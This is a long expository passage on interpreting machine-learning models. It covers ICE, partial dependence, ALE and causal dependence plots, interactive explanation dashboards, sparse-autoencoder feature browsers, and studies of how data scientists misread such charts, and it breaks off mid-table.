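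Grouping similar curves keeps all the cases and still gives a readable plot. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) clusters curves with similar slopes, draws the average of each cluster, and then searches for a simple rule that describes the cluster's members, such as "weekend" in a model of bicycle rentals. The result depends on how many clusters the user asks for. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) tested the method on simulated data with a known interaction. Two clusters separated the curves well, but with five, some clusters still mixed curves of different shapes.

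Their own method looks for the rule and the groups together. A program tries every possible split of the cases on each of the other features, such as "at most one late payment" against "two or more". For each split it adds up the squared distances between the centred curves and the average curve of their group:

$$\sum_{g}\sum_{i \in g}\sum_{k}\Big(\hat f^{(i)}_{\text{cent}}(x_k) - \bar f_g(x_k)\Big)^2$$

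Here $g$ is a group, $x_k$ is a grid value and $\bar f_g$ is the group's average centred curve. The program centres each curve on its own mean, not on its value at one end. It keeps the split with the smallest total and then tries to split each group again. For $\hat f = x_1 x_2$, splitting on $x_2$ brings the total to zero, so the analyst gets two accurate plots and learns which feature interacts with $x_1$.

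Splitting on one feature at a time can still fail in principle. Suppose the model is $\hat f = x_1 x_2 x_3$, where $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. A split on $x_2$ alone leaves as many rising as falling curves in each group, so the total doesn't improve and the program has no basis for continuing.

### How many cases lie behind each part of the curve

A partial dependence plot looks equally reliable along its whole length, even where the model had little data to learn from. If only 3 of 1,000 applicants have a debt ratio above 80 percent, the curve at 90 percent still averages 1,000 predictions and can look smooth.

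Friedman marks the deciles on the horizontal axis, the values that divide the cases into ten equal groups. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each ICE curve at the case's actual value. In their plot of a neural network that rated white wines, the predicted rating for many wines low in alcohol fell as the pH increased and then began to rise. There were no dots on the rising part, so the network was extrapolating, probably from the upward trend among stronger wines.

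Molnar and colleagues recommend grid values that follow the distribution of the data, such as quantiles, rather than evenly spaced ones. If a single applicant has a debt ratio of 500 percent, an evenly spaced grid puts most of its points where there are no applicants.

### How far the curve could move

The curve also depends on which cases are averaged. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) show that, for a fixed model and a sample independent of its training data, the variance of the curve's height at a given point is the variance of the ICE curves there divided by the number of cases. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, half the ICE curves are at +1 and half at −1 when $x_1 = 1$, so their variance is 1. The standard error of the average is therefore 0.1 with 100 cases and 0.05 with 400. Molnar and colleagues suggest recomputing the plot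 on resampled data, which gives a similar estimate for any model.

This error is often the smaller problem. Neither it nor the spread of the ICE curves shows whether the model itself would have turned out differently. *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (2021) gives the example of a model that predicts the same number for every case, but with high uncertainty. Its ICE curves are identical, so their spread is zero.

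An analyst has to retrain the model to see how much the curve depends on training. Molnar and colleagues simulated a feature with no effect on the outcome and trained random forests on samples of 100 cases. With so few cases, a single plot can suggest an effect that isn't there, so they drew ten plots, each from a newly trained forest, to show how much the curve varied by chance.

Molnar, Freiesleben and König turned this into a procedure. They refit the model about 15 times on resampled training data, compute each curve on the cases left out of that refit, and average the curves. Because the refits share many of the same cases, the curves resemble one another more than curves from fresh data would. They correct for this when they draw a 95 percent confidence band around the average:

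$$\overline{PD}(x) \;\pm\; t\,\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_2}{n_1}\Big)\,s^2(x)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of refits, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of training and left-out cases, $s^2(x)$ is the variance between the curves at $x$, and $t$ comes from the $t$-distribution with $m - 1$ degrees of freedom. If 15 refits of the lender's model, each trained on 63.2 percent of the data, give curves with a standard deviation of 2 points at 40 percent debt, the band there is ±3.5 points. Without the correction term $n_2/n_1$, it would be ±1.1 points.

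In simulations with linear models, some uncorrected intervals contained the true value only 30 to 40 percent of the time. The correction raised this to about 80 to 90 percent for partial dependence, still short of 95 percent. More refits don't solve the problem, because they keep narrowing the band without adding new information to the data.

The procedure changed the curve for age in a data set of 918 people, some with heart disease. A single random forest's curve, drawn with a variant of the plot that avoids unrealistic cases, had a bump at around 50. In the average over 15 refits, the bump was smoother and the band was wider, but the strong rise in risk at around 55 remained. A researcher studying heart disease should prefer the averaged curve, but a hospital checking the forest it uses needs that forest's own curve, because the bump affects its patients' predictions.

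Refitting one type of model doesn't show what another type would have learned. *Beyond the Single-Best Model* (2025) therefore averages the curves of all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one. It also uses resampling to show how much the average depends on which of these models the analyst includes.

Practitioners also disagree about whether to compute the plot on training data or held-out data. Held-out data are cleaner in theory, but in simulations by Heiß and colleagues, the bias from using training data was negligible and the larger number of cases usually mattered more. Cross-validation, which trains several models and computes each one's curve on the data it didn't see, was often better still. For a boosted-tree model deliberately overfitted to 1,250 cases, it reduced the variance of one feature's curve from 0.226 with training data to 0.129.

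But refitting cannot expose an error that all the refits share. In the same set of simulations, two features had a correlation of 0.9. With a well-tuned boosted-tree model and held-back data, the mean squared error of one feature's curve was 0.301, and variation between fits and samples accounted for only 0.012 of it, so a confidence band would have been narrow and in the wrong place. A likely reason for the error is that the plot averaged predictions for combinations of the two features that were very rare in the training data.

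## Partial dependence when features are correlated

When features are correlated, a partial dependence plot creates cases that don't occur in reality, because it changes one feature and leaves the others alone. *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives the example of a plot for living area in a house-price model, which would at some point set the area to 30 square metres for every house, including those with ten rooms. The predictions for these imaginary houses count as much in the average as the predictions for real ones.

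Extrapolation means making predictions outside the region covered by the data. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, separates two objections to it. Some combinations of feature values are impossible, such as a six-year-old who is 193 centimetres tall, so there seems little reason to want predictions for them. Others are possible but missing from the training data, and the model's predictions for them may be badly wrong. Grömping considers the second problem more important.

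This problem doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Grömping simulated 2,000 cases with two features correlated at −0.9. She fitted a linear model of the correct form and two random forests, and all three explained 95 to 96 percent of the variation in the training data. She then compared their predictions with the truth on a grid that included the empty corners, where the two features take values that never occur together. The mean squared error was 0.04 for the linear model, but 133 and 336 for the forests.

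The model's errors carry over into the plots. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) trained a small neural network on 200 cases with two closely correlated features, and repeated this 50 times with new data. The networks predicted about as well as the noise in the data allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

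Correlation doesn't always distort the plots this much. In *PDP and Correlated Features*, Kronseder fitted linear models to simulated data in which two features had a correlation of 0.9, and the plots matched the true effects in all 20 simulations. Because the true effects were linear, the models were also right where there were no data.

### Three curves for one model

Suppose a house-price model uses living area $x_1$ and number of rooms $x_2$, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the data the two are always equal, and the houses are spread evenly over the range. The model is

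$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 10(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

The squared term is zero for every real house, so the predictions for these houses range from 0 to 2. A model without that term would fit the data equally well.

Partial dependence combines each living area with every number of rooms:

$$PD(x_1) = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + 10\left[\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}\right]$$

This curve is U-shaped, so a reader would conclude that the model predicts the lowest prices for medium-sized houses. The curve starts at 3.83, nearly twice the highest prediction for any real house.

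An analyst could avoid the imaginary houses by averaging the predictions for real houses at each living area. Apley calls the result a marginal plot, or M plot. In this example, the M plot is the line $2x_1$, which mixes the effects of living area and number of rooms. Even if the model used only the number of rooms, the M plot would still rise with living area, because bigger houses have more rooms.

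An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot uses the real houses too, but it averages *changes* in their predictions. The model's gradient with respect to living area is $1 + 20(x_1 - x_2)$, which equals 1 for every real house. Adding up these small changes from left to right gives a line with slope 1.

| Living area | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 3.83 | 1.83 | 4.83 |
| Average prediction for real houses (M plot) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
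| Accumulated local effects | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

### How to compute an ALE plot

Apley introduced ALE plots in 2016 and published the final version of the method with Jingyu Zhu in 2020. A program does the following:

1. Divide the feature's range into bins, usually so that each bin holds the same number of cases.
2. For every case in a bin, run the model twice, once with the feature at the bin's upper edge and once at its lower edge. Leave the other features as they are, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
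3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from the leftmost bin to the rightmost.
5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

As a formula, the curve at the upper edge of bin $m$ is

$$\widehat{ALE}(z_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{bin } k} \Big[\hat f\big(z_k, x_C^{(i)}\big) - \hat f\big(z_{k-1}, x_C^{(i)}\big)\Big] - c$$

where $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the edges of bin $k$, $n_k$ is the number of cases in it, $x_C^{(i)}$ stands for the other features of case $i$, and $c$ is the constant that centres the curve.

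For houses of about 30 square metres, the program might subtract the predictions at 29 square metres from those at 31. Both predictions in each subtraction are for the same house, so whatever the rooms add to the price on their own cancels out. The M plot doesn't use this subtraction. In all 50 of Apley's simulations, the ALE curves were close to the true effects.

ALE plots are also faster to compute than partial dependence plots, because they need only two predictions per case, however many bins there are. Apley modelled the incomes of 30,162 people from 1994 US census data. An ALE plot for one feature took about 9 seconds, and a partial dependence plot with 100 grid points took about 9 minutes. In this case the two kinds of plot looked almost identical.

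*TWICE* (2026), a study of wages in Portugal, supplements its partial dependence plots with ALE plots because age and length of service are correlated, and a young worker with long service is unrealistic. Other work uses ALE to score how important each feature is, as in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025). A common way to score importance is to shuffle a feature's values among all the cases, which creates the same kind of unrealistic cases as partial dependence. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) instead moves each case only to the edges of its ALE bin.

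### What ALE does not solve

An ALE curve adds up small changes in the predictions for different cases, so it doesn't show how the prediction for any single case would change across the feature's whole range. In the house example, the curve rises by 1 between the smallest and the largest living area. The smallest house has a prediction of 0. Changing only its living area to 1 would raise the prediction to 1 + 0 + 10 = 11, and changing its rooms to 1 as well would make it 2. Molnar therefore warns against interpreting the curve across bins when features are strongly correlated. He adds that if the correlation is very strong, it only makes sense to study what happens when both features change together.

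The result can also depend on the bins. Suppose the last term of the house-price model were $10(x_1 - x_2)^3$. The gradient would still be 1 for every real house, but with bins of width $w$ the program would calculate a slope of $1 + 5w^2$, because moving a house to the edge of a wide bin is itself extrapolation. The slope would be 1.05 with ten bins and 2.25 with two. Very narrow bins contain few cases, so the curve becomes jagged. Apley used 500 bins for the census data, or about 60 people per bin. When every bin holds the same number of cases, the bins are widest where cases are scarce, so the curve is least local there. In his chapter, Molnar mentions an automatic method from 2023 that widens a bin only while the effects inside it stay roughly constant.

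Grömping's main objection is about interactions. In her simulated example the true formula is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 200 + x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_1 x_2$$

and $x_1$ has an average of 10. For any single case, the prediction is a straight line in $x_2$ with a slope of $-0.5 + 0.1x_1$. Partial dependence averages these slopes over everybody and gives a straight line with a slope of 0.5, whatever the correlation between the features. ALE averages them only over the cases near each value of $x_2$. With a correlation of −0.9, cases at $x_2 = 40$ have an average $x_1$ of 13.6, so the slope there is 0.86. At $x_2 = 60$ the average $x_1$ is 6.4 and the slope is 0.14. The ALE plot bends, although no individual case has a bent curve. With a correlation of +0.9 it bends the other way.

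Grömping concludes that ALE plots are defective because they put part of an interaction into the curve for a single feature. Apley had already argued that when correlated features interact strongly, it is unclear whether single-feature curves mean anything, and that neither plot is obviously better. Grömping replies that one could use the same argument to excuse M plots.

She is right that the bent curve could mislead readers, who can't tell from it whether the model treats $x_2$ differently at 40 and at 60 or whether the cases there are different. But the bend correctly shows that raising $x_2$ slightly increases the predictions more for the cases at 40 than for those at 60, and someone deciding about those cases might want to know that.

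Her results for random forests are also less favourable to partial dependence than her conclusion suggests. For the less accurate forest with a correlation of −0.9, the ICE curves rose near the real cases and fell elsewhere. At every value of the feature, more curves were falling than rising, so the partial dependence plot was almost flat. The ALE plot rose at roughly the true rate in the middle of the range.

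Grömping still recommends partial dependence plots, but with ICE curves and dots marking the real cases. For strongly correlated features she suggests stratified plots. To make one, the analyst groups the cases by the correlated feature and draws a partial dependence curve for each group, only over the values that occur in it. She tried this on a random forest that predicted the fuel economy of 392 cars from engine size and other features. Among the least powerful cars, predicted miles per gallon fell steeply as engine size increased, but among the most powerful the curve was fairly flat. A guide for medical researchers, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), advises against partial dependence plots for highly correlated features and suggests stratified plots for finding interactions.

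ALE plots of two features are easy to misread for a different reason, which is that they leave out each feature's own effect. In Apley's census model, the two-feature plot falls by 0.5 for 75-year-olds as their working week goes from 35 to 80 hours. It looks as if longer hours lower their chance of a high income. Adding back the effect of hours alone turns this into a rise of about 0.6. (Both numbers are on the log-odds scale, a transformed probability.)

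### When the question is about the model

The squared term in the house-price model is harmless for the houses in the data, but it might make the model predict an absurd price if a seller typed in the wrong living area or an architect designed a huge house with one room. The partial dependence plot includes such responses in its average, while the ALE plot leaves them out. Partial dependence is therefore the right average for showing what the model would output if somebody set one feature and left the others alone.

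*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for Shapley importance scores, between which features carry information about the prediction in the data as they are and what effect intervening on a feature would have. Extrapolation is a problem when an analyst is asking the first question.

*Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”* (Zhao, 2024) explains when a partial dependence curve shows the average effect of setting a feature on the model's output. The curve shows this effect if the other inputs stay the same when the plotted feature changes. Hidden common causes don't distort the result in that case, because the output depends only on the inputs. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, NeurIPS 2024) also covers features that influence one another. It proves that partial dependence and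 ICE plots show the direct effect of a feature on the prediction, with any features it influences held at their original values.

An ALE plot needs a different assumption to have a causal meaning for the model's output. According to Zhao, the plot shows the effect of a small change in a feature while the other features keep the values they would have had at that feature's old level. The program takes those values from the cases in the bin. This works if living area influences the number of rooms, but not if a hidden common cause, such as the builder's budget, determines both.

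Molnar's chapter suggests drawing both plots. If they agree, the analyst can use the partial dependence plot, which is easier to interpret, and if they differ, she should use ALE. This is sensible for describing typical cases, but a large difference is also a warning that the model behaves strangely away from the data or that features interact. An auditor should find out which before discarding either plot. For a specific worry, such as huge one-room houses, running the model on those houses would be better than reading an average over every combination. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) also demonstrates that partial dependence plots can be deliberately manipulated.

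### When the question is about the world

A homeowner is more likely to ask whether an extension would raise the price of the house than whether it would raise a model's prediction. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that the formula for partial dependence is the same as one that Judea Pearl had developed for estimating causal effects, called the back-door adjustment:

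$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int E[Y \mid X_S = x_S,\, X_C = x_C]\; dP(x_C)$$

The left side is the average outcome $Y$ if somebody sets the feature $X_S$ to $x_S$ for everyone. The right side averages the expected outcome over the other features $X_C$, as a partial dependence plot does with a model's predictions. The two sides are equal if $X_C$ meets Pearl's back-door criterion:

- None of the other features is an effect of the plotted feature.
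- The other features block every "back-door path", a route by which a common cause could make the plotted feature and the outcome vary together.

The model must also be close to the truth, so extrapolation is again a problem. Zhao points out that the causal formula requires overlap, meaning that the relevant combinations of features must occur in the data. The houses in the example have no overlap because living area and rooms are always equal. The data therefore can't show what extra space is worth without extra rooms, and neither can the two plots.

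Zhao and Hastie tried a causal interpretation on data from 506 areas around Boston. They plotted predicted median house prices against air pollution (the concentration of nitrogen oxides) for three types of model. The predictions hardly changed until pollution reached about 0.67 on the data's scale, then dropped. To call this the effect of pollution, Zhao and Hastie had to assume that pollution doesn't influence the other features, such as the crime rate, and that there are no unmeasured common causes. They based these assumptions on their own judgement and left open whether the drop was causal.

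The distance to Boston's employment centres violates the first condition, because location can influence crime and other features. Houses further out were more expensive in the raw data, but predicted prices fell with distance in the ICE plot, which holds crime and all other features fixed. Zhao and Hastie suggest that people will pay more to be close to the centre if two districts are otherwise the same, but that central districts have disadvantages that outweigh this. The ICE plot suits a buyer comparing otherwise similar houses, but it leaves out the effects distance has through crime and the other features.

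Loftus and colleagues developed causal dependence plots to include these indirect effects. The analyst first writes down a causal model of how the features influence one another. For each grid value, the program sets the chosen feature to that value, works out how the features that depend on it would change, and runs the predictive model on the result. Loftus and colleagues call the average curve total dependence.

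In their simulated example, parental income $P$ raises school funding $F$, and both affect graduates' starting salaries $S$. Apart from random noise,

$$F = 2P^3 \qquad\qquad S = F - P^2$$

If $P$ rises from 0.5 to 1 and funding stays fixed, the salary falls by 0.75. If funding rises as it normally would, the salary increases by 1. The partial dependence plot of a random forest trained on these data rose slightly where the true direct effect was falling.

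The two kinds of curve can also disagree on real data. Loftus and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the level of one protein in human cells from the levels of other molecules. As the level of a protein called PKA increased, the partial dependence and ALE curves both fell overall, but the total dependence curve rose.

In the house example, the total dependence plot matches the M plot if a larger living area always leads to proportionally more rooms. Enlarging a house then raises its prediction by $2x_1$, so the line that mixed the two features is correct. If living area doesn't affect the number of rooms, total dependence is the U-shaped partial dependence curve. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know whether living area affects the number of rooms.

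Causal knowledge is often hard to get, and Loftus and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong causal model can produce a misleading plot. When they were unsure whether parental income affected school funding, they drew the curves for both possibilities and shaded the area between them.

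## Interactive dashboards for exploring a model

An analyst who makes a static partial dependence plot has to choose the feature and the cases beforehand. If the curve looks odd, she has to write more code to find out why. A dashboard saves her this work only if it lets her edit a case and rerun the model, find the most similar case with a different outcome, compare error rates between groups, or see where a single case lies on a global plot.

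### How the operations work

Editing is the simplest operation. The program copies a case's row of data, replaces the values the user has changed and runs the model again. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this with a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Raising one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000 increased the score for a high income from 0.336 to 0.991. Repeating the edit over a range of values gives the case's ICE curve. The What-If Tool uses ten evenly spaced values by default.

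To find the nearest case with a different outcome, the program measures the distance from the selected case to every case with a different prediction and picks the closest. By default, the What-If Tool adds up the differences over all features:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{j\ \text{numeric}} \frac{|a_j-b_j|}{\sigma_j} \;+ \sum_{j\ \text{categorical}} p_j\,\mathbf{1}[a_j\neq b_j]$$

$\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$, and $p_j$ is the probability that two randomly chosen cases have the same value for it. Suppose income has a standard deviation of $20,000, and half of all applicants rent while half own a home. If a renter's and a homeowner's incomes differ by $10,000, the distance between them is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

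For the person in the census data, the nearest case with a high-income prediction had capital gains of zero. This looked odd, because raising the person's gains had also produced a high-income prediction. The curve showed that the network had learned to treat small gains, but not zero or large ones, as a sign of a low income.

The distance formula affects what users find. Wexler and colleagues describe MIT students who trained a classifier to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whom to search or frisk. Apart from the date and time, the nearest case with the opposite prediction differed only in the officer's ID for many encounters. The students concluded that the officer mattered more than the person's age, gender or race. But if 100 officers each made the same number of stops, a different officer would add only 0.01 to the distance, while a difference in any two-valued feature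 adds at least 0.5. The tool would therefore show a case with a different officer first, even if another feature had a larger effect on the prediction. The students' finding shows that changing the officer can reverse a prediction, but not which feature matters most.

Other dashboards generate an edited case instead of looking for a real one. Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard searches for the smallest changes that would reverse a prediction. Its documentation gives the example of Taylor, who would have got a loan by earning $10,000 more a year and having two fewer credit cards.

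To compare groups, the program divides the cases by one or two features and counts the errors in each group. It needs cases with known outcomes, so a lender can use only records of past borrowers. If the model would have refused 20 of the 50 borrowers under 25 who repaid, its rate of wrongful refusals for that group is 40 percent. In the What-If Tool, users can also set a different approval threshold for each group and see how the error rates change.

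Linking connects a global plot to single cases. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, built a dashboard for additive models, which give each feature its own curve $f_j$ and add up the results:

$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

When a user selects a house in Gamut's table, a dot appears on every curve, and a second chart shows how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the predicted price. In one example, two houses had nearly equal predictions, $190,606 and $188,620. A quality rating of 8 added $22,295 to the first house's prediction, while a rating of 6 subtracted $14,340 from the second's, so other features must have made up the difference.

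Gamut's curves are the model itself, so they apply exactly to every house. For a model whose features interact, a dashboard should also draw the selected case's ICE curve, because the global curve is only an average.

### The tools and their upkeep

Gamut was a research prototype, but several other dashboards are available as software. The What-If Tool needs only a model's inputs and outputs, and can load about 100,000 rows of ordinary tabular data on a laptop. The InterpretML library, best known for a modern kind of additive model, shows that model's curves and individual predictions in interactive charts. The Responsible AI dashboard combines InterpretML's explanations with error analysis, comparisons between groups and generated counterfactuals. Users can define a group once and examine it in every view.

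Dijk's *explainerdashboard* builds a web page from a few lines of code, with partial dependence plots, feature contributions, performance charts and what-if edits. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (*Explaining AI Without Code*, 2026) added partial dependence plots and two other kinds of explanation to DashAI, a program that lets non-programmers train models through menus.

Developers still maintain InterpretML and explainerdashboard. The March 2026 version of InterpretML changed its visualisation code (*github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7*, 2026). The January release of explainerdashboard made it compatible with newer versions of the software it depends on (*oegedijk/explainerdashboard*, 2026).

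The What-If Tool seems to be dormant. The last release listed on RepositoryStats is from October 2021, and as of May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, the code had not changed since September 2024. The status of the Responsible AI dashboard is less clear. In early 2025, the latest open-source release listed in RepositoryStats' *microsoft / responsible-ai-toolbox* was from July 2024. But Microsoft was still directing customers to the dashboard in March 2025, when it removed an older explanations tab from its Azure cloud service, according to a moderator's reply to Smith (2025) in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*.

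### A session with the loan model

Suppose Ines, a loan officer, uses a dashboard to look into the refusal of Hugo's loan application. (All the numbers are invented.) The lender approves applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80 percent, and Hugo's is 76 percent. He is 23, earns $30,000 a year and owes $12,000, so his debt ratio is 40 percent. His accounts are two years old on average.

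Ines raises Hugo's income to $45,000, but the prediction stays at 76 percent. She opens the plot for income and sees that Hugo's ICE curve is flat, although the partial dependence plot for all applicants rises. The model must therefore use income for some people. She selects past borrowers under 25 and finds that most of their curves are flat too. The model would have refused 40 percent of the under-25s who repaid, compared with 15 percent of older borrowers who repaid. She hypothesizes that the model ignores income for young applicants.

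However, young people also tend to have short credit histories. To find out which of the two matters, Ines edits Hugo's case again:

| Age | Average age of accounts | Income | Predicted repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 2 years | $30,000 | 76% |
| 23 | 2 years | $45,000 | 76% |
| 40 | 2 years | $45,000 | 76% |
| 23 | 5 years | $30,000 | 76% |
| 23 | 5 years | $45,000 | 82% |

Making Hugo older doesn't help, but once his accounts are five years old, the extra income gets him approved. The model seems to ignore income for people with short credit histories, many of whom are young. Ines should still repeat the edits on other applicants, because the model may treat them differently.

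This is the best argument for interaction. A printed set of ICE curves coloured by age might have led Ines to her first hypothesis, but it couldn't have shown her that the hypothesis was wrong. A programmer could make the same edits in code, so the main advantages of a dashboard are speed and access for people who don't program.

Wexler and colleagues report two cases in which a dashboard led users to discover a bug. A researcher at a large technology company noticed that the curve for one feature was flat in every case they opened, and suspected that the model was ignoring it. A check of the code showed that a bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in everyday use for some time. In the other case, an engineer compared two models that predicted a health measurement and saw that one almost always gave higher values. The code that prepared that model's data had swapped patients' first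 and last measurements. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because the test data contained the same mistake.

Both examples come from the tool's developers, and neither compares the tool's users with people using ordinary plots. They do show that a dashboard can help people find faults that accuracy figures don't reveal.

### Dashboards for language models

The income that a loan officer edits in a dashboard has a clear meaning on its own, but a single word in a text rarely does. Many dashboards for language models therefore display features from inside the model. Researchers often find these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs the model's internal activity using only a few of its own many units at a time. Ideally, each unit responds to one concept that people can recognise, such as sports statistics.

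*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a dashboard for models that classify texts. The paper demonstrates it on a model that sorts news articles into four topics, using an autoencoder with 6,144 internal features, 8 of which are active for each word or piece of a word. Each feature's page shows the passages that activate it most, the model's errors on articles that activate it, and a box where users can try their own text.

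Users can also rank the features by a particular error, such as labelling a science article "Business". For each feature, the program calculates what percentage of the articles that activate it have this error. If a feature is active in 200 articles and 30 of those are science articles labelled "Business", it scores 15 percent.

Neuronpedia offers similar pages for many open language models and lets users search about 50 million internal features and other directions in the models' activity. It added 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. One page describes a feature that makes the word "Dashboard" more likely to come next and is active on only 0.003 percent of the text. Neuronpedia also links its pages to graphs of how features influence one another, so selecting a point in a graph shows that feature's page.

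These pages show what activates a feature, but not what fails to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to each feature's top examples, and checked whether the feature responded. Most features usually did, but of 1,347 that had seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Human judges looked at a sample of the texts that had failed to activate a feature and found 79 percent indistinguishable from the real examples, so the failures were mostly not due to poor imitations. A user who sees ten harmful requests at the top of a page may therefore wrongly assume that the feature detects harmful requests in general.

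Testing a feature by hand can also mislead. Kerrigan and colleagues note that a passage copied from the examples into the test box may produce a different response, because the rest of the article influenced the original response.

### Pitfalls of interaction

A dashboard has all the faults of the plots it displays. For example, a partial dependence plot of correlated features is just as misleading in a dashboard as on paper. Interaction also creates new problems.

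One problem is that users can create cases that make no sense. When Ines raised Hugo's income to $45,000, the dashboard left his debt ratio at 40 percent, which would mean he owed $18,000. If Hugo got a pay rise and still owed $12,000, his ratio would fall to 27 percent, and the model might approve him. Ines learned how the model uses the income field, but not what would happen if Hugo earned more. Other edits describe people who can't exist, such as an 18-year-old whose accounts are 20 years old. A designer could reduce the problem by recalculating features that depend on one another and warning users when an edited case is far from any real one.

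Generated counterfactuals have the same weakness. Microsoft presents Taylor's example as information that helps people get the outcome they want. But closing two credit cards could also change the average age of Taylor's accounts, and the new application might fail.

Searching through many groups will also turn up differences that are due to chance. Suppose a data set has ten features, each divided into four ranges. There are 45 pairs of features and 16 combinations of ranges for each pair, which makes 720 groups. Even if the model is equally accurate for all of them, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will flag about 36. A user who looks only at the most striking group will almost certainly see a difference, even though it is due to chance. She can guard against this by searching one half of the data and then using the other half to test any pattern she finds.

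Small groups make this worse. The Responsible AI dashboard displays at most 5,000 cases, so a group that makes up 1 percent of the data has only about 50. If its true error rate is 20 percent, the measured rate will typically be off by five or six points. Similarly, in a ranking of 6,144 internal features by error rate, a feature that is active in only two articles, both misclassified, has a rate of 100 percent and goes to the top unless the user filters out rare features.

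Users may also stop at the first plausible explanation. Ines could have reported that the model ignores young people's incomes, and both the curves and the error rates would have seemed to support her. Hohman and colleagues noticed that data scientists using Gamut were eager to rationalise its explanations without first questioning whether they were correct. To test a hypothesis, a user should try an edit that would give different results if a rival explanation were true, as Ines did when she changed Hugo's age and account history separately.

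Finally, a dashboard can show too much. *explainerdashboard* has a simplified one-page version and lets users switch off individual tabs. For language models, the number of internal features is an obstacle. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is now finding the relevant features rather than extracting them, and proposes a map that groups similar features together.

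More links between views don't always help. In an early version of the What-If Tool, moving the approval threshold immediately rearranged all the points in a chart of the data. Users found the constant movement confusing, so Wexler and colleagues replaced the chart with tables of errors and simple curves, which users much preferred.

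## Whether data scientists and other users read plots and dashboards correctly

Ines could correct her first hypothesis about the loan model because she knew what Hugo's flat income curve meant. In experiments with real users, many people misread such charts, and even professional data scientists often accepted them without question.

### Finding faults planted in the data

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues asked six data scientists which problems they often ran into, and built those problems into a test. The test used 1994 US census data and models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven employees of a large technology company each explored the data and one model in a notebook, a page that combines code, text and charts.

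Six participants had charts from InterpretML's additive model, and the other five had SHAP charts of a different model with almost the same accuracy. Both tools showed the overall importance of the features, the effect of one feature and the reasons for a single prediction. Everyone got a printed tutorial.

For one of the planted faults, the researchers changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. Analysts often fill in missing values with an average. The change made the model's predictions jump at exactly 38, which was clearly visible in the chart for age.

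| Problem | Participants who noticed it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

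The scoring was generous, because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing a problem. The two problems that most participants noticed were also the ones that depended least on reading the charts. For one of them, the researchers asked outright whether the 1994 model would work on current data. The other four were faults in the data, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 chances. Even so, they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

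Some participants saw the strange pattern and explained it away. One said of the peak at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP and gave the highest possible confidence rating. The test could not have exposed the fault because it used the same corrupted data as the model. Several people trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available, but two made little use of their tool because its charts didn't explain enough.

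The study shows that people can miss a fault even when they have a tutorial and a chart that shows it. All eleven participants had charts, so we can't tell whether they would have found more or fewer faults without them.

### What the axes mean

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. Half of them, chosen at random, saw manipulated charts of overall importance and single predictions. The researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

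They also asked participants to describe the axes in their own words. One axis of each chart shows a score, such as a SHAP value. In a chart of one feature, this score is the amount the feature adds to or subtracts from the prediction. If the feature is age, a peak at 38 means that age raises the prediction most at 38. A 38-year-old may still get a low prediction because of their other features.

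| Description of the score axis | Chart of one prediction | Chart of one feature | Chart of overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
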